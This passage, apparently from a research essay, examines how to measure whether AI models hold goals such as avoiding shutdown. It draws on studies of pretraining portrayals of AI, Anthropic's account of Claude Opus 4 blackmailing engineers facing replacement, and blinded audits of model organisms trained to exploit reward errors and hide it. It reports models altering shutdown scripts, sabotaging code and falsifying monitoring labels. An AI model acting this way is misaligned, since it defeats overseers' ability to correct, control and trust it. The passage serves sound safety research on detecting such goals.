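Three leading judges from three developers were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Among the six frontier models, errors correlated about as strongly between models from different developers (0.42) as between Gemini models (0.40). Mixing in small open models gave the most independent panel, though its majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three leading judges. Using a different kind of automated judge may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two decision-model judges erred in many of the same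 places as language models. The paper could not explain why.

None of these studies measured goals, and errors about whether a model resisted shutdown may overlap more or less than errors about sentences. The effective number also doesn't measure whether the panel's errors match those in the tested model's self-report, which matters most here. In the engineers' bad case, one judge's score correlates with the self-report at 0.45. If the judges differ only in their private noise, averaging more of them removes that noise and raises the correlation toward 0.67. The panel also tracks the goal better, up to the earlier ceiling of 0.45, but shared error still accounts for four fifths of its higher correlation with the self-report.

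### Counts, people and outside judges

The engineers can score the same behavior in three ways, each with different weaknesses. The easiest to run is a count or a record from the environment. They can compare the shutdown script before and after the scenario and log whether the system stopped on schedule. Most of the work is building the scenario so that the software records these facts. These records don't show when a model leaves the script alone but talks the dispatcher into postponing the shutdown, or whether an edit to the script was resistance or an accident.

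Word-based counts need checking against human ratings before use. Contreras counted phrases such as "I can't" as a sign of guardedness, but the count correlated at −0.42 with people's ratings of guardedness, apparently because it picked up polite deflections. Word count did better as a measure of verbosity, correlating at 0.44 with human ratings. It also correlated at 0.87 with the judges' ratings, so the judges added little to a simple count. The models' self-reported verbosity correlated with their actual word count at only 0.12.

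Human ratings of a subsample show where the automated scores go wrong. Contreras paid US$2.50 for a session of six replies, or about $380 for the 906 ratings he used. Those ratings had a reliability of 0.47 for responsiveness. The Spearman-Brown formula, which predicts how reliability grows with the number of ratings, implies that reaching 0.80 would take about 4.5 times as many ratings and cost roughly $1,700 for 25 models. The engineers would probably pay more, because reading an agent's log of an evening's routes takes longer than reading a chat reply.

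Researchers should draw the subsample for human review at random within each scenario family and include transcripts on which all the judges agree. Sending people only the disputed cases would hide the mistakes that all the judges share. People have blind spots too. For example, they may accept a polite explanation for an altered script, and no check in this section will catch an error that they share with the judges.

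Judges should come from a different developer than the model they score. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges scored models from their own families higher after controlling for quality, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Hiding the name of the model that wrote an answer is a poor substitute for excluding judges from the same developer. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, hiding names reduced judges' preference for their own answers by only about 8%, and removing the scoring rubric did not weaken it.

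Excluding a developer's own judges does not remove every shared bias. *Preference Leakage* (2025) describes judges that favor models trained on text those judges generated, which can happen even when the judge and the model come from different companies. Engineers who use open judges can check for a familiarity effect, as *Who Judges Matters* (2026) does, by recording the probability each judge assigns to the text it rates and testing whether that explains its scores. Contreras's study also excluded developers' own judges, and the judges' ratings still matched self-reports on responsiveness.

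Excluding judges also means that different panels score different models. In Contreras's study, two judges scored the ten models that shared a developer with a judge, and three scored the other fifteen. If the excluded judge is lenient, those ten models look worse regardless of how they behaved. To correct for this, the engineers can have every judge score the same transcripts, from models unrelated to any judge, and subtract each judge's average leniency or harshness from its scores.

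The engineers could estimate how strongly the judges' errors correlate from about 100 transcripts with trusted labels, roughly the number that the filtering methods of Hossain and colleagues needed. A low correlation does not show that a panel is reliable. In a controlled test, Hossain and colleagues reversed reference labels so that one group of judges, all biased by a response's position, was wrong together. The overall correlation among the votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0, but the majority verdicts became less reliable.

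The engineers should correlate the self-report separately with the environment record, the human ratings and the judges' scores. If the correlation is 0.50 with the judges' scores and 0.15 with the record, they should read the transcripts where the two differ before deciding which to trust, because the record may have missed resistance that the judges detected.

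## Varying what the model learned about AI in pretraining

The same training affects a model's results on every test, so the measures still share one source even when engineers use separate scenarios, separate conversations and judges from other developers. That training includes a lot of writing about AI, from safety research to films in which a computer refuses to be switched off. If the delivery firm's model has learned to act like the computer in the film, its choices, statements and activations can all match that character, however the engineers collect them. Researchers have to compare models trained on different writing about AI to find out how much of the agreement comes from such portrayals.

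### How a story could reach all three measures

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text. To predict how a story continues, it needs some account of what the characters want. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model learns in this way to simulate many characters, which they call personas, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Post-training soon establishes that the Assistant is an AI, so the model infers the rest of the character partly from the AIs it has read about.

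Their evidence covers all three kinds of measure, but never all three for the same goal in the same model. For behavior, they cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The model saw no examples of Pangolin responding in German, but it answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarizes a similar result for behavior closer to misbehavior. Training on documents stating that language models exploit loopholes in their training rewards made models exploit them more, and training on documents stating the opposite made models exploit them less.

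Marks and colleagues wrote the opening of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, including a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, and the model finished the sentence with "making paperclips". Paperclips are a stock example in writing about AI takeover, and the researchers find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training encouraged this goal. An engineer who recorded the sentence as a self-report of the model's goal would have measured what the model had read in pretraining.

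As evidence about activations, they cite a study of versions of GPT-4o that had become broadly malicious after being trained on a narrow set of bad examples. The internal pattern that most strongly controlled the malice was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text.

Marks and colleagues see this reuse as an advantage for probes, since developers can find deception in a model by studying how it represents deceptive people in ordinary text. The reuse also fits the earlier finding that activations from Gemma's pretrained version partly predicted the finished model's task preferences. But if one stored character drives the model's choices, self-reports and probe readings, these measures are much less independent than they look.

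They are unsure how much of an assistant's behavior their account explains, and one of their experiments suggests that it is incomplete. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message in which a coin flip decides whether the user asks an ordinary probability question or asks for help with a mass poisoning. The model continued with the side that led to the probability question 88% of the time and with the other side 1%. Across many variants of this test, the pretrained version usually gave the two sides about equal probability. Post-training therefore added this preference, so portrayals of AI in pretraining can't be its only source.

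### Pretraining models on different accounts of AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the influence of portrayals directly. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the text about AI. Each model read 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of longer and better documents, a stage called midtraining. The main comparison has four versions:

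- The unfiltered model read whatever the web text said about AI.
- The filtered model read almost nothing about AI. A blocklist removed documents that mentioned names such as HAL 9000 or OpenAI, technical terms such as "transformer", or a machine in combination with a word such as "kills". It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text, which the researchers replaced with other documents from the same collection.
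- A third model read the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs take misaligned actions. These are actions that go against what their developers intend, such as deceiving them or avoiding shutdown.
- A fourth read the unfiltered text plus as many documents in which AIs face similar situations and act as intended.

The test was a set of 4,174 questions that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from material on AI safety. Each question describes a short scenario and gives two options. In one scenario, the model designs its own successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The researchers had other models write the synthetic documents for the 2,671 questions drawn from articles and similar sources, with about 2,800 of each kind per question. They had none written for the 1,503 questions drawn from textbooks. They asked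 every question in eight formats, with the options in both orders.

They also trained versions on about a tenth as much synthetic text, added only late, either during midtraining or in a further billion tokens at the end. The table gives the share of misaligned choices. The last column shows results for the same models after post-training, on the article questions, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

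| Text about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misaligned examples throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Misaligned examples in midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 42% |
| Misaligned examples at the very end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Aligned examples throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
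| Aligned examples at the very end | 1% | 1% | 9% |

A model that always picked the first option would score exactly 50%, because every question appears in both orders. The unfiltered model's 45% is therefore close to no preference, and that model also leaned more toward one answer position than the other versions did. The 9% and 74% scores are both strong preferences. Tice and colleagues trained each version once, so the differences between versions include any variation between runs on the same data. That variation could partly explain a gap of 6 points, but is unlikely to explain a gap of 36.

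Misaligned documents spread through all of pretraining raised misaligned choices by 6 points on the article questions and had no effect on the textbook questions, which had no matching documents. In midtraining, the documents raised the rate by 22 points on the article questions and 20 on the textbook questions, and at the very end they raised it by 29 and 28. The late results suggest that the model learned something more general than answers to particular scenes, which is all the first result would suggest by itself. The researchers cannot explain why timing matters so much.

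#### What survived post-training

Tice and colleagues then gave every version the same post-training, on about 2.15 million example conversations and then about 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The differences shrank, but most remained. The model that had read aligned examples throughout still chose the misaligned option 25 percentage points less often than the unfiltered model. Further training on 728 million tokens of Python code and multiple-choice questions left the rates roughly unchanged.

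The model trained on misaligned examples throughout was less misaligned than the unfiltered model (21% versus 34%). The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier to target in post-training. So a designer can't assume that more text about misbehaving AIs always leads to more misbehavior in the finished model.

The post-training was also milder than what large developers use. Its safety examples mostly covered requests from users for harmful material, not deception or power-seeking by the model, and it included no reinforcement learning.

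#### What the experiment measured

Tice and colleagues measured only choices among fixed options. They acknowledge that realistic tests would need long tasks and tools, which their models are too small to use. They collected no open-ended self-reports about goals and read no activations, although they released the models and suggest probing them as future work. Asking a model what it would do in a described scene is also close to asking for a self-report, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue about such tests in general. The study therefore shows that portrayals of AI can change one measure, but leaves open whether the other two would have changed with it.

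A second multiple-choice test, which measured personality, suggests that the effect was narrow. The Big Five scores hardly differed between the pretrained models. Filtering raised scores for manipulativeness and similar traits, probably because a model trained on little text about AI answers closer to chance. The model trained on filtered text plus misaligned examples had the lowest scores for these traits, whereas a generally malicious character would score high. Post-training removed most of these differences.

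In a side experiment, general fiction with kind AI characters, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, had far less effect than the documents written around the test questions. The researchers think this may be mainly because those documents resembled the test.

### Anthropic's explanation for blackmail

In Anthropic's tests before the 2025 release of Claude Opus 4, the model sometimes threatened engineers after learning that it could be replaced. In May 2026, the company said that the original source of this behavior was "internet text that portrays AI as evil" (Euronews, 2026). Anthropic staff described the research behind this statement in a post.

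In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations for the behavior. Post-training might have rewarded it by accident, or some other part of training might have generalized badly. Alternatively, safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary chats, might have left gaps in agent settings, where the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave. They favor the third explanation, partly because misbehavior decreased during further reinforcement learning.

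Two experiments support the link to portrayals of AI. In a related test, where Claude Sonnet 4 could sabotage cancer research, it misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. The researchers infer that the model behaves worse when it departs from the character that safety training had shaped. They also trained models on fictional stories about AIs that behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. Together, these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail and many described ordinary difficult conversations with users.

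This is weaker evidence about the cause than the public statement suggests, because good stories could lower the blackmail rate whatever had raised it. Kutasov and colleagues did not remove the bad stories from pretraining or trace the blackmail to particular texts, and they say in their post only that the model "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction. The filtering experiment by Tice and colleagues is a more direct test, but it used much smaller models and no blackmail scenario.

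### A disposition or a script

Even if portrayals do cause the behavior, the engineers still have to decide whether their three high scores show a goal. The Next Web (2026) argued that Claude had learned a pattern from stories about cornered AIs, that the test matched this pattern, and that none of this is mysterious in the way a genuine goal would be. On this reading, the model learned a script for a recognizable scene from the portrayals, and its choice, statement and activations are all part of that script. Their agreement is misleading because the model has no lasting tendency to keep itself running outside such scenes.

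The other reading is that the stories changed what the model tries to bring about in general. If so, the model has a goal by the definition used here, and the three measures' agreement is correct. A goal learned from fiction is still a goal, just as an ambition someone takes up after reading a novel is still an ambition.

Marks and colleagues describe a more precise version of the script reading, in which the model may be simulating a whole story where a helpful AI goes bad, rather than an AI that plans to go bad. Questioning the Assistant or probing for its intentions might then reveal no plan to go bad until the point in the story where the AI changes.

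Existing results are mixed. The best evidence that a score can change in one kind of scenario and hardly anywhere else comes from Anthropic's attempts to remove the misbehavior. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on tens of millions of tokens of scenarios much like the test. When the training answers also explained the model's ethical reasons, its misbehavior rate in the test fell from 22% to about 3%. But this kind of training barely improved its behavior on a broader automated assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone, yet it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Bad behavior learned in pretraining might also be limited to scenarios like the ones it was learned from.

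Three million tokens of a different kind of data worked as well on the test and better on the broader assessment. This data consisted of conversations in which the user, not the model, faced an ethical dilemma and the model only gave advice. Both this data and the stories about ordinary conversations changed behavior in the scene without resembling it, which is easier to explain if the training changed something general about the character. The late documents that Tice and colleagues used also affected questions they were not written for, but those questions came from the same literature on AI risk, and a model could recognize the genre.

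Misbehavior outside the classic shutdown story would also be evidence against the idea that models follow a narrow script. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists a July 2026 study of frontier models from several developers that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels used to monitor AI and coached whistleblowers. Few stories about AI feature coaching whistleblowers. But the summary doesn't identify a source for the behavior, so it shows only that the problem isn't limited to shutdown scenes.

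A model that is acting out a story can still do damage. If a real shutdown notice looks enough like the one in the story, the delivery firm's model will alter its script under either reading. The two readings make different predictions about the rest of the model's work, where no one is looking for behavior that resembles a film scene.

### Changing the portrayals and watching all three measures

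To distinguish between the interpretations, researchers vary what a model has read about AI and see which of the three measures change. They then check whether the same measures change in situations that no portrayal of AI covers.

The delivery firm's engineers would need at least three versions of one model. One is trained on added documents in which AIs protect themselves, one on documents in which AIs accept being switched off, and one on documents about an unrelated subject, because extra training can change a model whatever the documents are about. The engineers test each version on the usual shutdown scenarios and on a routine task in which a dispatcher asks it to cut 5% from next year's software budget, with no mention of shutdown. One budget line pays for the server that the model runs on, and another pays the same amount for a comparable service. The behavioral score is how much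 more often the model spares its own server's line than the other one. The engineers read the probe while the model works on the budget, and in a separate conversation they ask the model how much it matters that each service continues.

| Measures that move in shutdown scenes | Measures that move in the budget task | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| All three | All three | The documents installed a disposition, and the agreement is correct |
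| All three | None | The documents installed a script, and the agreement misleads |
| Self-report only | Self-report only | The documents changed how the model describes itself |
| None | None | The added documents are not a shared source, or there were too few of them |

Suppose the self-preserving documents raise the rate of altered shutdown scripts from 20% to 60%, and the rate at which the model spares its own budget line from 50% to 80%. The effect on the uncovered budget task (30 points) is then 0.75 times the effect on the covered shutdown task (40 points). If the budget rate had risen only to 52%, the ratio would be 0.05. The ratio is rough because a model may find one task harder than the other, but that would not erase a difference as large as the one between 0.75 and 0.05.

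#### Changing a finished model

Training each version from scratch is expensive. Tice and colleagues put the cost at about $35,000 for each of their small models. Researchers usually fine-tune a finished model on synthetic documents instead, a method they also use to implant known behaviors.

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, found that this shortcut damages the model. They trained models on documents that describe an AI with a particular quirk, such as promoting itself, and that mention invented companies and products. After the standard procedure, Qwen3-14B gave a 53% probability that the Tyrell Corporation, from the film *Blade Runner*, is real. The unmodified model gave 3%. On Llama-3.3-70B, a score for how firmly the model prefers one item over another fell from 84.8 to 41.6. An engineer who compared such a model with the original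 might see choices, self-reports and probe scores all change together because the training had weakened the model's preferences, not because of the documents' content about shutdown.

Their alternative, which they call grafting, trains on the pretrained version of the model and records how its weights change. They then add that change to the finished model:

*grafted weights = finished weights + (pretrained weights after the documents − pretrained weights)*

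Grafting imitates a model that read the documents before post-training, without repeating the post-training. With grafting, the Tyrell Corporation's probability was 18%, and Llama's preference score was 73.3. On Qwen3-14B, probes fitted on the unmodified model also worked better after grafting than after the standard procedure, which is useful because this test needs one frozen probe for every version. Their AUROC for telling real things from fiction was 0.84 on the unmodified model, 0.75 after grafting and 0.65 after the standard procedure. On Llama-3.3-70B, the AUROC differed little between the methods.

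The study also shows that documents can change what a model takes to be true much more than they change its behavior. On Llama, grafting installed belief in the invented companies slightly more strongly than the standard procedure did (97.8 against 94.8 out of 100). But the quirks showed up much less in the model's answers, scoring 42.5 against 74.6, where the unmodified model scored 27.2. A second stage of training, which taught the model to conceal the quirk but also repeated the quirk in some transcripts, almost entirely closed this gap in behavior. If engineers graft in documents about AIs that protect themselves, the model may therefore describe AIs as self-preserving without acting that way.

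#### How much of the test anyone has run

Tice and colleagues varied the portrayals of AI and measured the model's multiple-choice behavior. Nutter and colleagues collected behavioral, self-report and probe measures, but for quirks and for beliefs about which companies exist rather than for a goal. They used cases that the documents didn't cover to test for damage to the model. Kutasov and colleagues varied the documents and tracked both the model's behavior and its statements about its values. None of the three studies measured choices, self-reports and activations for the same goal, both in scenes that the documents cover and in scenes that they don't.

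The study by Kutasov and colleagues comes closest for the first two measures, behavior and self-report. They trained many models on different amounts and mixtures of documents about the constitution. Models that recalled the constitution better also tended to do better on open questions about their values and on the blackmail test. The researchers take this as a sign that the models had partly internalized the text. But much of the variation between the models came from the documents, so models that had only learned a script from them would show the same pattern. By the loading formula, if the amount of text correlates at 0.8 with each of two measures, the measures correlate at 0.64 even if nothing else connects them. Comparing models trained on the same amount of text, or computing the partial correlation with the amount held fixed, would be more informative.

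Kutasov and colleagues also found that the models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. The gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5. A model that has learned a description of a character may not fully apply it to itself, so the engineers should ask their self-report question both ways.

### What the test can't settle

When a model has read hundreds of billions of tokens, no one can be sure that its training data contains no portrayals of AI in a given situation. Tice and colleagues designed their blocklist to catch all 230 documents about misbehaving machines in a hand-labeled sample, and it also removed many harmless technical articles. The engineers can search for texts that resemble their budget task if they use an open model with published training data, but not if they use most commercial models.

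A null result in the budget task is also ambiguous, because the model may not have noticed that one of the lines pays for its own server. The engineers can check by asking, in another copy of the conversation, which service runs the model. If it doesn't know, the result is not evidence about its goals.

Grafting requires the weights of both the pretrained and the finished model, which developers of the most capable systems rarely release. If the delivery firm rents its model from such a developer, its engineers can run the test only on a similar open model. They would learn how far portrayals can shift the three measures together in that model, but they would have to assume that portrayals can shift them at least as easily in their own.

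## Checking the measures against an implanted objective

Comparing versions of a model shows which measures change together, but researchers still have to infer whether any version has a goal. They can avoid that inference by training a model to have a goal or behavior they chose in advance, which is called an implanted objective. Researchers call a model built this way a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people.

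The record of what the engineers put into the model is an external criterion, a standard that does not depend on the measures under test, so it can expose an error common to all three. The engineers can count how often each measure is high in models with the goal and in models without it, rates that the first worked example assumed to be 80% and 20%. They can also see whether the measures are wrong on the same models, which gives them the error correlation for the effective-number formula.

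### From implant to score

The delivery firm's engineers could run such a test in five steps.

1. Train copies of an open model to avoid shutdown, either on chats in which an assistant does so or on documents that describe an assistant doing so.
2. Verify that the training worked, using scenario families that neither the training data nor the measures draw on.
3. Blind the testers. A colleague who takes no further part mixes in copies with no implant, gives every copy a code name and keeps the key.
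4. Apply each measure separately, with every cutoff written down beforehand.
5. Open the key and score each verdict.

Here the testers know that they are looking for shutdown avoidance, but not which copies have it. Most published tests are harder because the testers have to find out what the implant is. Those tests show how well people or software can search a model, which is related to but different from how well a measure detects a goal specified in advance.

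### What blinded auditors have found

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the best-known search of this kind in 2025. They trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. The errors were fictional, such as a supposed preference for answers that mention a country's population in parentheses. The implanted behavior comes closer to a goal than most implants do, because the model pursued one outcome, a high score, across many kinds of request. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four blinded teams found the objective.

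With only four teams, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 19% to 99%. The teams also had several tools, so their success doesn't give a hit rate for any single measure. No team can repeat the test, because its members would already know the implanted objective.

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with a language model that can repeat the search as often as needed. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Each version plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 hidden behaviors. Most of these are habits, such as flattering the user or inventing citations. A few resemble goals, such as steering conversations to make the user emotionally attached, or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

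Each behavior was implanted in two ways. Half of the models learned from 6,000 chat transcripts, 3,000 that demonstrated the behavior and 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned from 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which researchers observed PRISM-4 behaving that way. All the models were then trained, in a milder or a stronger form, not to admit the behavior, so any failure to report it is partly a result of the experiment's design.

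The searching agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every run with ten guesses. Another language model counted a run as a success if any guess matched the implanted objective.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | What it does | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
| Text completion, automated | The model continues many pieces of raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
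| User sampling, automated | The model writes what the user would say next | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, automated | The tool writes the first words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Petri summaries | Another program's reports on test conversations with the model | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | A direction for honesty added to the activations | 22.3% |

Tools that read activations helped less than the best tools that only read text. On the document-trained models with the milder concealment training, five tools that read or change activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, but on the matching transcript-trained models success stayed at about 34%. Honesty steering did harm because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent pursued those false admissions.

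The Petri summaries also produced false leads. In half of the runs where the agent read them, it tested ideas from them, such as self-preservation, that it almost never raised when it only had chat. A team looking for shutdown avoidance should therefore count false alarms as well as hits. AuditBench can't provide a count of false alarms because all 56 of its models have an implant.

The success rates don't translate directly into hit rates for probes or self-reports, because allowing ten guesses makes success easier and requiring the agent to come up with the right idea makes it harder. The agent sometimes failed to do this even when it had good evidence. One model, for example, wrote fake solutions to impossible programming problems. A tool that splits activations into readable features returned a feature about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions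 about coding and missed the behavior.

### Models that describe what they learned

Before the concealment training, all the document-trained models often admitted their behavior. Most transcript-trained models did not do so reliably, though some did when the researchers wrote the first words of the answer for them. The document-trained models had read thousands of times that PRISM-4 behaves in a particular way, so they could answer correctly by repeating the text. Their self-reports and behavior agreed because the same documents taught both. An admission from a transcript-trained model is better evidence that a model can report a learned behavior, because its training showed the behavior without describing it.

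In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) tried to get an accurate report from a model that did not give one. Using an open copy of the model that exploits reward errors, they trained a small set of extra weights that stay off while the model answers and switch on afterwards to review the answer. The examples used to train these weights contained none of the fictional reward errors.

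| Who reviews the answer | Flagged answers that exploited an error | Wrongly flagged clean answers |
|---|---|---|
| The implanted model itself | 0% | 0% |
| Unmodified Llama, reading the same answers | 46.1% | 1.7% |
| The implanted model with the extra weights on | 96.6% | 4.7% |

The gap of about 50 points between the last two rows comes from comparing the reviewer with an outside reader when the correct answer is known. Dietz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer has access to knowledge that an outsider lacks, and its written reviews often named the fictional errors. But unmodified Llama, the outsider in this comparison, had never seen those errors in training. A fairer outsider would be a model that learned about the errors in the same way but did not write the answers. If that model also flagged 96%, the review would show that the implanted model remembers its training material,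 but would reveal little about whether it can report why it gave a particular answer.

Self-reports also need to be compared with those of models that have no hidden behavior to report. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained five small models, each with one hidden behavior, and a control for each. One of the five argues against shutting down or replacing AI systems, but only when its instructions indicate that no one reviews its answers. Its control was trained on the same user messages, always paired with a well-behaved reply.

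The researchers tried ten ways of getting each model to admit to the implanted behavior. In one, they asked whether its opinions about AI shutdown depend on being monitored, and started its answer with "Yes". A judge read 100 completions per method and model. The implanted models and the controls admitted to the behavior at indistinguishable rates, so an engineer who tested only the implanted model would have counted its admissions as correct self-reports without learning that models without the implant make them too.

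### Implants verified by behavior

Training a model to have an objective does not guarantee that it acquires that objective, so researchers check, nearly always by testing its behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each model 50 scenarios and had a language model score the replies. Every model showed the behavior it was trained to have more strongly than the original Llama did. The scenarios came from a modified version of the process that had generated the training transcripts, so the transcript-trained models were tested on material much like their training data.

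Doing better than the original model is also a weak test. Kane and colleagues registered a stricter one before looking at the results. They screened 13 AuditBench models built on Qwen3-14B, a smaller model than the Llama used for the main results. To pass, a model had to show its behavior in more than 50% of responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and the lower end of the 95% interval for its lead over the unmodified Qwen3-14B had to be above 20 percentage points. Seven passed. The six that failed included the models meant to favor Russia's interests, to promote themselves, to defer to mistaken users and to flatter users.

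A failure may mean that the training did not install the behavior, or that it installed one that the new prompts did not bring out. Either way, the criterion is uncertain for almost half of these models, and an engineer who trusted their labels would mark some correct verdicts as misses.

Dropping the models that fail a behavioral check causes a different problem. Suppose the engineers train 20 copies to avoid shutdown, and 14 pass the check. Ten of those 14 report the goal, as does one of the six that failed, so the self-report's hit rate is 71% among the copies that passed and 55% among all 20. The correct rate is 71% if the six never acquired the goal, but 55% if they acquired it and the check missed it. In the second case, the engineers have thrown out the five copies that both measures missed, which could have revealed a shared error.

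The behavioral measure's hit rate on the 14 is also near 100% by construction, so the engineers can't use those 14 to validate the measure. Medical researchers face a similar choice when some patients never take the drug, and they usually analyze everyone they assigned to treatment. The engineers can do the same and report both figures.

### Traces of the training

Researchers usually implant a behavior by training a model briefly on material about one subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that such training leaves clear marks on the model's activations. Their technique averages the difference between the trained and original models' activations over the first few tokens of text unrelated to the implant. Researchers can then translate this average into words, or add a larger multiple of it to the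 activations and read what the model writes. Either method can reveal what the training was about.

For a probe, these traces are a shared source of error that exists only in the test. Suppose the engineers' probe responds to any text about shutdown. A copy trained on 40,000 documents about shutdown may carry traces of them into every conversation, so the probe would score high whether or not the copy has the goal of continuing to run. The probe would then agree with the known answer because it detected the training material.

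The traces can also appear in the model's answers. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, a research note posted online in 2026, reports 18,584 completions from document-trained Qwen versions of the AuditBench models, collected without telling the models that they were PRISM-4. In 15.2% of the completions, the model mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional maker. Of 300 such leaks that the researchers had judged, 41% came from prompts unrelated to AI or the model's identity, and in about half of those the model also presented its hidden quirk as documented fact. So in roughly 3% of all completions, the model disclosed its quirk in response to an unrelated prompt.

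Automated text completion, which had the best result in AuditBench, succeeded on more than 80% of runs with document-trained models. With transcript-trained models its gains were modest, and they largely disappeared after the stronger concealment training. The tool prompts a model to continue raw text, and it does well on models that learned from raw text. The 58.0% average therefore partly reflects how the researchers built the models, since an unplanned goal comes with no set of documents describing it.

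#### Damage from the training

The Arcadia researchers argue that implanting an objective also damages the model. They measured how consistently a model prefers some outcomes to others, and almost every model organism they tested did much worse than the model it came from. Nutter and colleagues had found a similar loss after training on synthetic documents. This loss matters for measuring goals because a model with inconsistent preferences may choose one thing and report another even if each measure works.

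Commenters on the note disputed part of this. One of the AuditBench researchers replied that they had trained the Qwen models without written reasoning, which probably explains the broken reasoning Arcadia found, and that their main results came from the Llama versions. Another commenter thought the loss of consistent preferences might be real but the other evidence of damage was weak, since a model trained to be poetic should be expected to follow precise instructions less well. The same commenter agreed that the implants are more conspicuous than they should be for a hard test of auditing methods. These replies don't explain why the models brought up PRISM-4 in unrelated answers.

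In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 small models with three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines when the subject is military. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. How easily tools that read activations found the quirk still depended heavily on the training method, and the ranking of methods changed with the quirk, the tool and the base model.

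The tools often had more trouble detecting the quirk in two kinds of model. Researchers made one kind by building the quirk into the preference training that the original developers had used, and the other by training a fresh model on answers from a model that already had the quirk. Both methods produce the behavior but leave a less conspicuous trace, so high scores on the usual model organisms may overstate how well the tools work.

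Damage to a model can also make an implanted quirk harder to detect. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) describes two models that showed the same cake quirk at the same rate, 71%, but one chatted normally and the other repeated itself. The logit lens, which translates a middle layer's activations into the words they would predict, picked up quirk-related words more often in the normal one. Across 19 of the models from Szablewski and colleagues, the logit lens did better on those that had kept more of the original model's general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76).

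A test on implanted models can therefore make a measure look better than it is, because the training left an easy trace, or worse, because the training broke something the measure relies on. The two faults also call for different remedies. Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated data into the training weakened the traces. Wang and colleagues found that mixing in chat data cost some models quality in ordinary conversation, and advise against doing it arbitrarily. They prefer training on pairs of better and worse answers, and then moving the result part of the way back to the original:

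*final weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights*

At *q* = 1 the model has the full implant, and at *q* = 0 it is the original model. The engineers can lower *q* until the model answers ordinary questions normally, as long as the implant is still detectable.

### A test that can reveal dependence

Each way of implanting a goal favors some measures, so the engineers should use several and report the results separately.

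| Route | How it can mislead the test |
|---|---|
| Documents that describe the behavior | The model can repeat the text, so self-report looks accurate |
| Chats that demonstrate the behavior | Test scenarios may resemble the chats, so behavior looks reliable |
| Preference training with the behavior worked into the developers' own data | Few obvious traces, but it requires access to that data |
| Answers copied from a model that already has the behavior | Few obvious traces, but the implant inherits any flaw in the first model |

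The engineers also need more than one kind of control model without the implanted objective. Some should get the same amount of training as the implanted model, but on an unrelated subject. Others should be trained on documents about a different AI system that avoids shutdown. These models will have the vocabulary and activation traces of shutdown avoidance without any instruction to avoid shutdown, so a probe that only detects the subject will score high on them. The engineers have to check that these models didn't learn to avoid shutdown from the documents.

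Finally, the engineers should record every measure's result on every model, because average hit rates don't show whether the measures fail on the same models. Suppose they compare behavior with self-report on 40 copies with an implanted objective and 40 without.

| Verdicts | 40 copies with the goal | 40 copies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Both high | 23 | 6 |
| Only behavior high | 7 | 2 |
| Only self-report high | 1 | 2 |
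| Both low | 9 | 30 |

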